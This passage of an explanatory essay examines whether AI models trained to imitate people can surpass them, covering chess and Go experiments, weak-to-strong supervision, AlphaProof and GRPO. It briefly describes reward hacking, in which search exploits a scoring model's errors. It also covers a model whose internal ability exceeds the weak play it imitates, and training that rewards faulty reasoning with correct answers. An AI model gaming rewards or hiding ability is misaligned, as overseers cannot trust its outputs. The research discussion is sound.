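In words, each expert must tend to write more of the text where that expert is better. The proof adds two inequalities, one for beating each expert. The model differs from $a$ only when it answers as $b$ would, so it beats $a$ exactly when the average of $g(b \mid x)(r_x(f_b) - r_x(f_a))$ is above zero. Swapping $a$ and $b$ gives the inequality for beating $b$.

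The theorem's condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it adds the two conditions together. Suppose the lawyer is better than the cryptographer in both fields and writes most of the legal text, while the two write equal amounts about cryptography. The theorem's expression is then positive, but the model scores below the lawyer because it mixes in the cryptographer's worse answers.

A model trained on text effectively takes a vote in which people who write more have more influence. Selection in who writes about a subject can therefore lead the model to the right answer even when most people share a misconception. For example, most people may get Pennsylvania's capital wrong, but if officials and local reporters write most of the text about the state's government, Harrisburg may still be the most common answer in the data. The same effect makes the model's answers worse on subjects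 where the least reliable people write the most, such as astrology and conspiracy theories.

Developers can also weight sources deliberately. *REALM* (2026) describes a way to estimate each annotator's expertise from the labels and the annotators' identities, without quality ratings. The method treats each label as a mixture of the best prediction and a random guess. That assumption fails when many annotators share a misconception, and much of the text on the web has no reliable record of who wrote it.

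### Answering a question that no source could

Skill generalization, the remaining mode, concerns inputs that never appear in the training data. Abreu and colleagues use facts about invented people and places. One expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider heads its government. Neither can say who heads the government of the place where Glimmerhold died, because the answer requires two steps, or hops, and each expert knows only one. A model that has learned both facts might combine them.

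Nothing in the training loss forces it to. Abreu and colleagues compare two programs that fit the training data equally well. One stores a separate answer for every two-hop question it has seen. The other stores only single facts and looks up two in a row. The first is no help with new combinations, while the second handles them all. If training prefers the simpler program, and simplicity means having fewer stored entries, the second wins once

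$$|D| \ge |F^{(1)}| + \kappa_{\text{comp}}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of different two-hop examples in the training data, $|F^{(1)}|$ is the number of single facts, and $\kappa_{\text{comp}}$ is a fixed penalty for chaining two lookups. There can be many two-hop examples, because a place that is the answer to ten facts and the subject of ten others links 100 pairs of facts. But the training data include only pairs in which a single expert knows both facts, so the model can learn chaining only if the data contain enough of these pairs.

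The argument assumes that training finds the simplest program, and in the paper's experiment models succeeded at new combinations only some of the time. They did better with chain-of-thought, where a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Once the model has written "Galadron Abyss", each step is a question that some expert could answer, so the problem becomes skill selection.

### Cunningham's model

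Tom Cunningham reached similar conclusions a year before Zhang and colleagues, by a different route. His paper *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) represents a question as a list of features, each +1 or −1, and its true answer as a weighted sum of those features. Nobody knows the weights. People see the true answers to far fewer questions than there are weights, and infer what they can about the weights. They then write down questions and answers, and a computer with the same prior assumptions learns to predict what they wrote.

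When the computer learns from one person, it can outperform her only if her answers contain random noise that it can average out. Otherwise, if she records everything she observed, it answers every question exactly as she would, and if she leaves some out, it does worse than she does on questions her record doesn't cover.

With records from two people, the computer can do something neither of them can. Cunningham's example has three weights. Ann sees the answers to $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, -1, 1)$, and Ben sees the answers to $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 1, -1)$. Suppose the true weights are 5, 2 and 1. Ann's answers are 8 and 4, and half their difference gives the second weight, 2. Ben's answers are 8 and 6, and half their difference gives the third weight, 1. With both records, the computer can subtract these two weights from 8 to find that the first is 5.

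The imitator correctly answers 2 when asked about $(1, -1, -1)$. Ann knows that the first and third weights add up to 6. Her best guess is that each is 3, which gives her an answer of −2. Ben reasons the same way and guesses −1. Neither a vote between them nor an average of their guesses would come close to 2.

The gain depends on people recording what they saw. Cunningham conjectures that if Ann and Ben instead write down guesses for every possible question, the computer will learn the average of their beliefs. It would then answer −1.5 for $(1, -1, -1)$ and 2.5 for $(1, -1, 1)$, although Ann had seen that the answer to the second is 4. He concludes that language models work so well because people tend to write about what they know.

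Cunningham adds two mechanisms that do not depend on combining people. A computer with better prior assumptions than its sources could find a pattern they missed, as in the example of Brahe's journal. The quality of its answers would then depend on the prompt. If someone asks where Venus will be on a certain date, a good imitator answers as people would, using their theory. If the prompt is instead the start of an observation record for that date, the imitator has to predict what the observer saw, and its answer could be better. He knew of no clear example of a language model doing this.

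The other mechanism is tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't state. For example, they may judge texts better than they write them. A model that learned their judgements could search for the text they would rate highest. That search goes beyond imitation and is subject to the feedback version of the objection.

The linear model is a simplification. Cunningham notes that it treats each answer separately, whereas a language model builds an answer token by token. The propositions about voting are also limited, because experts often agree on a chess move or a capital city, but no two write the same essay, so there may be no majority answer for low-temperature sampling to select.

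### Which human levels an imitator can pass

All these mechanisms can take a model past the typical person, and transcendence by definition takes it past its best single source. Whether that source is also the best living expert depends on who wrote the data. In Proposition 3, a model trained on a source who moves at random most of the time plays perfectly, but only because in every position the best move is more common than any single error. Beginners will often break this condition by agreeing on a natural-looking mistake in positions where a champion's move is hard to see.

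The combined knowledge of all authors is a higher standard. Cunningham calls a model superhuman in the "super-strong" sense if it outperforms the best person on each question. Selection at temperature 1 cannot exceed this level, because the model's expected reward on each question is a weighted average of its sources' rewards. Low temperature can make the model more reliable than the best person on a question by removing that person's occasional mistakes, but the answer it gives is always one that some source would sometimes have given. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that denoising is not evidence that a model can produce solutions that a human expert could not devise.

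Generalization can go further, since no source would have answered the question about Glimmerhold except by luck, but the answer follows from facts that the sources had recorded between them. An imitator can therefore exceed its sources' combined knowledge if that means what each person could say when asked. Combining facts only brings it closer to the limit if combined knowledge includes everything that follows from their pooled records. With better prior assumptions, an imitator could also correctly guess a pattern that the records suggest but do not prove, though someone would then have to check the guess against new observations. Abreu and colleagues leave a further possibility, which they call skill discovery, outside their framework.

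## Experiments on models trained by imitation alone

The theorems on imitation describe an ideal learner with unlimited data. To test whether a real network can beat its sources, researchers must know how good each source is and train the model without rewards. Chess suits this test because players have ratings and their moves can be evaluated by engines stronger than any human.

### Training on weak chess players

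Zhang and colleagues trained several models of 50 million weights each on games played on Lichess, a free chess server, between January and October 2023. The full database for those months holds about a billion games. The models, ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500, are named for the highest player rating allowed in their training data. Zhang and colleagues trained them to predict the next character in strings that recorded each game's moves and result, without giving them the rules or the board position.

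The researchers rated the models by having them play Stockfish, a leading chess engine. To measure Stockfish's own strength at levels 1, 3 and 5, they first had it play several hundred games on Lichess against bots that imitate human players. These games rated the three levels at about 1552, 1842 and 2142, give or take 45 to 59 points. Each model then played 100 games against each level and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

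At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, though the paper also gives about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. Even the lower figure is 450 points above the model's cap. A player with that advantage should score roughly 93 percent against an opponent, so ChessFormer 1000 was far stronger than anyone it had learned from. As the theory predicts, the two models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

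Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at the lowest temperature and, for every move, sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched the engine's first choice rose only from 22.6 to 29.6 percent, so the model improved mainly by blundering less.

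Zhang and colleagues suspected that ChessFormer 1500 gained nothing because the players in its training data disagreed too little. They measured how widely players' choices were spread in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and the spread was largest in the data capped at 1000 and smallest in the data capped at 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500- and 2000-rated players. The evidence for this explanation is thin because there are only three datasets, they differ in skill as well as in diversity, and most positions after about move 16 are unique, so the measurement leaves out much of the middle of the game. The network might also be the problem, since a small model that has to work out the position from a list of moves may struggle to play much above 1500 whatever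 its data.

In a simpler test from the same paper, five simulated labellers each used a differently distorted copy of the correct rule to sort random data points into ten classes. A simple model trained on their labels beat the best labeller when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. Larger distortions make the labellers disagree more, but they also make each labeller less accurate, so this test does not separate the effects of diversity and skill either. The researchers also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, but nobody knows how well the people who wrote those models' training text would have done on the same questions.

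### Simulated experts who are mostly wrong

Abreu and colleagues ran controlled experiments in language. They took a network of about 54,500 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model replace the 25,000 people, places and other entities with invented ones, so that a model could learn these facts only from the experiment's training text. Each simulated expert received its own copy of the network, with some facts correct and others altered, and wrote paragraphs from it in simple sentences. The researchers then trained GPT-2 on the paragraphs and had it complete the facts.

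In the experiment on scattered errors, every expert knew the same share of the facts. With 100 experts who each knew 20 percent, the model answered over 80 percent correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. This worked because, on a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer while the other 80 scattered their errors over many invented names. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. Accuracy rose with the number of experts even though each expert's knowledge stayed the same, so this experiment is better evidence for the role of diversity than the ChessFormer comparison, in which skill changed too.

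For skill selection, the experts specialised. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert its own level of accuracy on each cluster, so that overall it knew 1 or 10 percent of the facts. An expert with accuracy $s$ on a cluster included a fact from it in a paragraph with probability

$$p = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)$$

At $\alpha = 1$, experts write nothing about clusters they know nothing about, and at $\alpha = 0$ they write about everything equally. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy at both levels of knowledge, and it did better the more the experts kept to what they knew. But the researchers tried only values of $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1. Even at 0.8, an expert is five times as likely to include a fact from a cluster it has mastered as one from a cluster it knows nothing about, and people on the internet may favor what they know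 less strongly than that.

The experiment is also a weaker test of shared misconceptions than its introduction suggests. The experts' errors seem to have been drawn separately, as in the experiment on scattered errors, and the model again gave its most probable answer, so some of its success may come from voting.

Combining facts from different experts proved much harder. Each expert now knew one cluster and made no mistakes. The test questions had two steps, like the one about Glimmerhold, and no expert knew both. The model, a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights, learned nearly all the single facts. Its training also included up to 80,000 two-step examples, each within one expert's knowledge. With all 80,000, it answered 34 percent of the new questions correctly. Shortcuts, such as naming the most common answer of the right type, would have scored 20 percent. Training on varied wordings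 of the single facts raised the result to 37 percent, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60 percent.

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, but the experts could supply no more. Larger models helped little in preliminary runs. A model trained by imitation can therefore learn all the facts an answer requires and still usually fail to give the answer, at least when it has to answer in one step.

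### A supervisor weaker than its student

The models in these experiments learned the relevant facts or skills from the same sources they were measured against. A commercial language model, by contrast, has already learned a great deal in base training by the time people label examples for it, so a labeller's mistake may contradict something it has learned. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) studied this situation at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human labeller.

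They first trained a small model on correct labels for a task. This weak supervisor then labelled new examples, mistakes included, and a larger model from the GPT-4 family learned from those labels. For comparison, they trained the larger model on correct labels as well. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{same student with correct labels} - \text{supervisor}}$$

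If the supervisor scores 70 percent, the student 80 percent and the same student with correct labels 90 percent, the share recovered is one half. A student that merely copied its supervisor would recover nothing. In almost all of the combinations that Burns and colleagues tried, the student beat its supervisor, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Share recovered with plain training on the weak labels | Effect of an additional method |
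|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and largest student, when training also rewarded the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Best first move in chess puzzles | Near zero for the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher when a chain of intermediate models passed the labels upwards |
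| Predicting which chatbot reply people preferred | About 10%, rarely above 20% | About 10 to 20 points more after next-token training on similar conversations |

The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, and further training on the supervisors' labels could make them worse. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to memorise errors.

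A student can gain in this way because it and the supervisor have learned different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which uses the same set-up with openly available models, gives the example of a student that is right 60 percent of the time, learns from a supervisor that is right 70 percent of the time, and ends up at 75 percent. It explains the gain through complementary knowledge. A student that keeps what it had already learned and adds some of what the supervisor had learned can become more accurate than either was at the start. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives a similar result in a simplified mathematical model, where a student can beat its teacher while training only on the teacher's labels if earlier training gave it features better suited to the task. Without enough of that advantage, the student never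 beats an optimally tuned teacher.

These results count against a strict feedback version of the objection, in which a judge's mistakes limit what a model can learn. They provide little evidence about the information version, because the student's extra ability came mostly from base training on human text. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this training may have included questions much like the test questions, so they also ran an image test with a student that had learned its visual features without labels. That student still recovered 40 to 60 percent of the gap.

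Language models may have more difficulty surpassing human supervisors than surpassing small models that supervise them. They have had far more training in predicting people's mistakes than in predicting another model's, so they could copy human mistakes more easily. Burns and colleagues give this as a reason why their results may be too optimistic. The labelling experiment with five human annotators described earlier shows that the worry is realistic, because the human labels limited a more capable model's performance.

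A chess model that imitates players of many strengths can have much more ability than it shows when imitating weak ones. Maia-2 predicts the move that a human of a given rating would make. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which it predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. Whatever rating the model was imitating, its internal activity still encoded 172 features of the position, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96 percent accuracy. They then retrained only the last layer, which turns this activity into a move, using the model's own correct choices at the highest rating. For the lowest band of ratings, the share of best moves on new positions rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent.

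Maia-2 could already solve these positions when imitating strong players, so the retraining did not take it past its best sources. Each retrained layer also helped mainly with one feature of the position and much less with others. Still, the experiment supports the earlier point that an imitator may be able to do better than its errors suggest.

### Imitating a chess engine

If imitation itself prevented a model from passing human level, it should do so whatever the model imitated. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to imitate Stockfish 16, a chess engine that plays far better than people. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million Lichess games, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. Their largest network, with 270 million weights, learned to predict these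 estimates. To play, it picks the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without looking ahead through possible continuations as Stockfish does.

In blitz, a fast form of chess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. Memorization cannot explain this, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The training positions came from people's games on Lichess, which also supplied ChessFormer's data. The two projects differ in many ways, including the size of their networks, but the most important difference is that a superhuman engine supplied the answers this network was trained to predict.

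The student remained weaker than its teacher, Stockfish. Against other programs on Lichess, the student was rated 2299, while Stockfish was rated 2713 with the same thinking time it had used to make the estimates. The student failed 4.6 percent of a set of chess puzzles, and Stockfish failed 0.2 percent. Larger networks came closer, but Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether size alone would close the gap. They think this kind of training is unlikely to make a model much better than its teacher. Voting would help little here, because the estimates came from a single source that made few random errors.

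The result needs two qualifications. First, the network was trained to predict how good each move is, which gave it much more information about a position than the chosen move alone would. In a comparison of small networks, one trained to copy Stockfish's chosen moves solved 65.7 percent of the puzzles and one trained on the values solved 83.3 percent, largely because the values provided more data. Second, the program had some help from Stockfish in games it was already winning. When its top five moves all looked almost certain to win and Stockfish agreed, it played Stockfish's choice, because otherwise it sometimes played aimlessly and failed to win.

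Ruoss and colleagues call their network's online blitz rating of 2895 against people grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think the evidence doesn't justify this label for any network that plays without search. Online blitz ratings run well above in-person ratings, and the network's rating was about 600 points lower against programs. To explain this gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions that programs would play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

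Puzzle scores can also be a poor measure of playing strength. Miłosz and colleagues began with a network that had learned to reproduce the search results of another strong engine, Leela Chess Zero. Further training on puzzle solutions raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, but its playing strength fell by about 258 points. Two thousand steps of RL, in which the network played against itself, added about 17 points at most. Burns and colleagues tested their chess models only on puzzles, so their results don't show that any student became a stronger player than its supervisor.

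### Sources at the top of the human range

None of these experiments trained a model only on the best humans. ChessFormer's results suggest what might happen as human sources improve. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 exceeded that cap by about 450 to 500 points, the one trained on players up to 1300 exceeded its cap by about 200, and the one trained on players up to 1500 showed no gain. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the limits of a small network may explain part of the decline. But it is plausible that better players would yield smaller gains, because a position that a grandmaster misjudges after long thought would probably mislead other grandmasters too, and a vote cannot remove errors that the voters share.

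A model that imitates grandmasters might still improve on their play by leaving out the mistakes they make in a hurry. Testing this would require training a model only on top players' games and then having it play those players in slow games, where they make fewer such mistakes. The networks that play without search have not even played top players in slow games. Miłosz and colleagues found no evaluation of any of these networks at classical time controls, the slow format of most top tournaments. The only games they found reported outside online play were a five-game exhibition against an opponent rated 2100.

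## Search and self-play in games and formal proof

In 2017, DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. Its teacher improved whenever the program did, whereas a network that imitates Stockfish learns from a teacher that never changes. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains that even reliable data from experts "may impose a ceiling" on a system that learns to copy them.

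Go allows an unusually direct test of this idea because researchers could play programs that started from human games against one that did not. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The earlier versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating human moves and then improved by playing against themselves. One of them beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016.

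### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

The program has one neural network, which takes a position $s$ and produces two outputs:

$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $p$ gives a probability for every possible move, and $v$ estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The weights $\theta$ start random, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move in a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for each move that led there. The share of simulations that went through each available move becomes that move's search probability, $\pi$.

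When the game ends, the program scores it as $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The squared difference moves the network's evaluation towards the actual result, and the last term keeps the weights small. The middle term is the same cross-entropy loss that language models minimise in next-token prediction, but AlphaGo Zero learned to predict the move probabilities produced by its own search instead of moves chosen by people. The improved network then guided the next round of searches, which produced better moves to learn from. A new version replaced the best version so far in generating games only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 games against it.

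### Why search can improve on the network that guides it

At each point, the search examines the move $a$ with the highest score, where

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the move's average evaluation so far, $p(a)$ is the probability the network gave it, and $N(a)$ counts how often the search has examined it. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ controls how readily the search tries moves it has rarely examined.

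Suppose that a position offers two moves. Move A captures a stone, and the network gives it a probability of 0.7. Move B is a quiet defensive move, with a probability of 0.3. The network rates the position after A at +0.2, but the opponent can reply by capturing a large group, and the network rates the position after that at −0.8. Every position the search reaches through B rates +0.1. With $c_{\text{puct}}$ set to 1 and unexamined moves counted as 0, ten simulations go as follows:

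| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move examined | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A, which the network prefers | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.30 | A | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.42 | B | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.36 | B | +0.1 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.30 | B | +0.1 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.27 | B | +0.1 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 0.25 | A | −0.8 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.26 | B | +0.1 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.24 | B | +0.1 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.23 | B | +0.1 |

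The search has examined A three times and B seven times, so the network's 70 to 30 preference for A has become a 70 to 30 preference for B, without anyone labelling B as better. To reject A without search, the network would have had to predict the opponent's capture. Because the search played the capture out, the network only had to evaluate the resulting position as bad. Training on the new preference makes the network more likely to choose B immediately in similar positions, so the next search can look further ahead.

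Search does not guarantee an improvement. If the network also misjudged the position after the capture, the search would still choose A. The results of finished games correct such mistakes, because a player who keeps choosing A will keep losing, but this can take a while. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned to handle them only late in its training.

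Search makes a very large difference. Silver and colleagues rated programs on the Elo scale, on which a player 200 points ahead wins about 75 percent of games. Their largest network, trained for 40 days, was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 when it used search. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* gives ratings of 3,526 for Lee Sedol and 3,661 for Ke Jie, then the world's top player. Ratings from different lists are only roughly comparable, but the network without search was probably weaker than the best professionals.

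### Human games compared with self-play

To compare AlphaGo Zero with a player trained on human games, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. It predicted 54.3 percent of the moves in a separate set of professional games. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0 percent after three days of training, and a larger version trained for 40 days predicted 51.3 percent. But AlphaGo Zero overtook the player trained on human games within the first 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger. Silver and colleagues plotted both players' ratings but did not give the final gap as a number.

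The network that predicted people better was therefore worse at Go, as expected under the target version of the objection. But the KGS games came from amateurs, so the comparison doesn't show how well a network trained only on professional games would have played.

Matches between the versions give larger margins, but they are harder to interpret:

| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating | Match results |
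|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, lost 0–100 to AlphaGo Zero after its three-day training |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, lost 11–89 to AlphaGo Zero after its 40-day training |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | None | 5,185 | |

AlphaGo Zero had a better network than AlphaGo Lee, so its 100–0 win is weaker evidence against learning from people than it looks. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on the same data, two design changes each added about 600 Elo points, which could account for much of AlphaGo Zero's lead.

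AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some hand-designed board features. Zero's 89–11 win over Master suggests that this human contribution did not help in the end and may have held the program back. But Master won all 60 of its games against top professionals, so learning from people first did not keep it at human level.

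AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, depended more heavily on human data. StarCraft II players command armies in real time and see only part of the map, so a program that begins with random actions has little chance of finding a coherent strategy. AlphaStar therefore began by imitating recorded games, which made it better than about 84 percent of human players. It then trained with RL against a league of its own past and present versions, with human games still guiding its exploration, and rose above 99.8 percent of ranked players. This put it ahead of nearly everyone whose games it might have learned from, but does not establish that it could beat the very best players.

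### New moves from old rules

During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later played previously unknown variations more often. DeepMind then applied the same approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a program called AlphaZero. Silver and Sutton write that AlphaZero found fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go and changed how people play both games.

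The rules of Go determine which moves win, so a defender of the information version can count these strategies as already contained in the rules. But people had studied Go for thousands of years without finding them, and a program given only the rules found them within days.

### What made Go suitable

Google DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero's method as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". This is true of human knowledge of strategy, but people gave the program the exact rules, which let it compute the position that would follow any move. They also gave it a network suited to a grid and made use of the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game.

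Practice required only computing time. The three-day run included 4.9 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. Every game also had a clear winner, but only because the researchers chose scoring rules that a program can apply to any final position. Human players can stop early and agree on who owns which territory, and a program cannot score such a game without ambiguity.

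Self-play also gave AlphaGo Zero an opponent of the right strength at every stage. A beginner who only plays a champion loses every game and learns little about which moves were better. Because AlphaGo Zero played itself, it could learn from both wins and losses even in its first, random games, and its opponent got stronger only as it did. Silver and colleagues note that their approach applies most directly to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole position.

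### AlphaProof and the step to mathematics

Mathematics also has exact rules when it is written in a formal language. Lean is a programming language for this purpose, and its kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step of a proof. People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, which are commands that change what remains to be proved. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) explains how DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. The unfinished proof is the position, and each tactic is a move. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search tries the tactics in Lean. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, which rewards short proofs.

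A game of Go always starts from an empty board, but no single starting point leads to all of mathematics, so AlphaProof needed a supply of problems. A specially trained version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several ways, which produced around 80 million formal statements. Many of these mistranslated the original problem. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was right 60 percent of the time. The errors did little harm in training, because AlphaProof tried to both prove and disprove each statement, which it could do even when the translation was wrong.

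Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaProof depended on human work throughout. Its network first learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs. Even during RL, people supplied most of the problems, and a tenth of the training examples came from those human proofs. The rest came from proofs and disproofs that the system had found itself and the proof checker Lean had verified.

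For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training after receiving them. Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof trained on these alongside the original. On past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, it solved 33.2 percent with two minutes of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips and 43.7 percent with 12 hours. Training on variants raised the share solved to 58.3 percent and took an average of 500 chip-days per problem.

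At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached (Google DeepMind, 2024). Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took two to three days for each solution, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six problems. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof refuted most of the wrong ones.

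### Formal proof in 2025 and 2026

At the 2025 Olympiad, ByteDance's Seed-Prover reached a gold-medal score with formal proofs, and a system called Aristotle produced formal solutions to five of the six problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also announced gold-medal results that year, but their proofs were in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check directly.

Smaller developers have since caught up on the older tests. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs*, the French company Mistral reports that its free model, Leanstral 1.5, solves every problem in miniF2F, which ranges from school mathematics to Olympiad level. It also solves 587 of 672 problems (87 percent) from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. AlphaProof's best result was 56.1 percent on a subset of the Putnam problems. But Leanstral solves only 34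 percent of a set of doctoral-level algebra problems.

Formal proofs have also become far too long for people to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic has announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with help from the company's Claude model and written in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the proof through its checker and expressed "full confidence" in it.

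A checker establishes only that a proof is valid for the statement in the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs. AlphaProof could train on faulty translations because proofs of them were still valid for the statements in the code, but it needed experts to translate the Olympiad problems so that the formal statements matched what people meant.

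### Tasks without exact rules

These systems show that a system that starts with human data can surpass the people who produced it. AlphaGo Master started from human games and beat the best players because it could test its own attempts against rules that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

Most uses of language have no such test. A program can compute the board after any Go move, but it can't compute how a patient will respond to medical advice. It could use a model to predict the response, but then the search would depend on that model's accuracy. An essay also has no final score. If a second network scores the essays, a thorough search may find ones that exploit the network's mistakes, which is reward hacking. In Go, the program's evaluations were often wrong too, but the results of finished games kept correcting them.

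Self-play from random beginnings would also fail to teach a system English, because the meanings of words depend on how people use them, whereas the rules of Go are enough to determine good play. Two programs that communicated only with each other might settle on a private code. A language model therefore has to learn from people at the start, as AlphaStar and AlphaProof did. Hubert and colleagues point out that even in mathematics, research requires new concepts and a sense of which questions are interesting, while competition problems use a fixed stock of concepts. Lean can check a proof about a new concept, but that check doesn't show whether the concept was worth inventing.

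## Experiments on what reinforcement learning adds to a language model

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, so everything it knew about Go strategy came from its own games. A language model starts RL with what it learned from human text, and it can only practise on solutions that this earlier training made probable enough to appear. Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether RL can teach such a model new ways to reason or only makes it use the ones it already had more reliably. If RL adds nothing new, any limit from imitation carries over to the finished model.

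### One update of GRPO

In RLVR, the model writes its reasoning and a final answer, and the verifier gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Most openly published studies use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to update the model's weights based on these rewards.

For each problem $q$, GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers, $y_1$ to $y_G$, and the verifier gives them rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward $\bar r$ from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$. The result is the answer's advantage:

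$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Suppose that a model makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. In its simplest form, the update moves the weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid q)$$

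where $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid q)$ is the change that most quickly raises the probability of answer $y_i$. If every advantage were 1, this would be ordinary next-token training on the model's own answers. With the advantages included, the update makes the two right answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable. Working versions also limit the size of each step.

A correct attempt has the most influence when it is rare. Its advantage is 2.65 if it is the only correct one of the eight, but 0.38 if seven are correct. The reward depends only on the final answer, so training reinforces a faulty argument that reaches the right number as strongly as a sound one.

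### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight are right. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out the chance that a group contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance is

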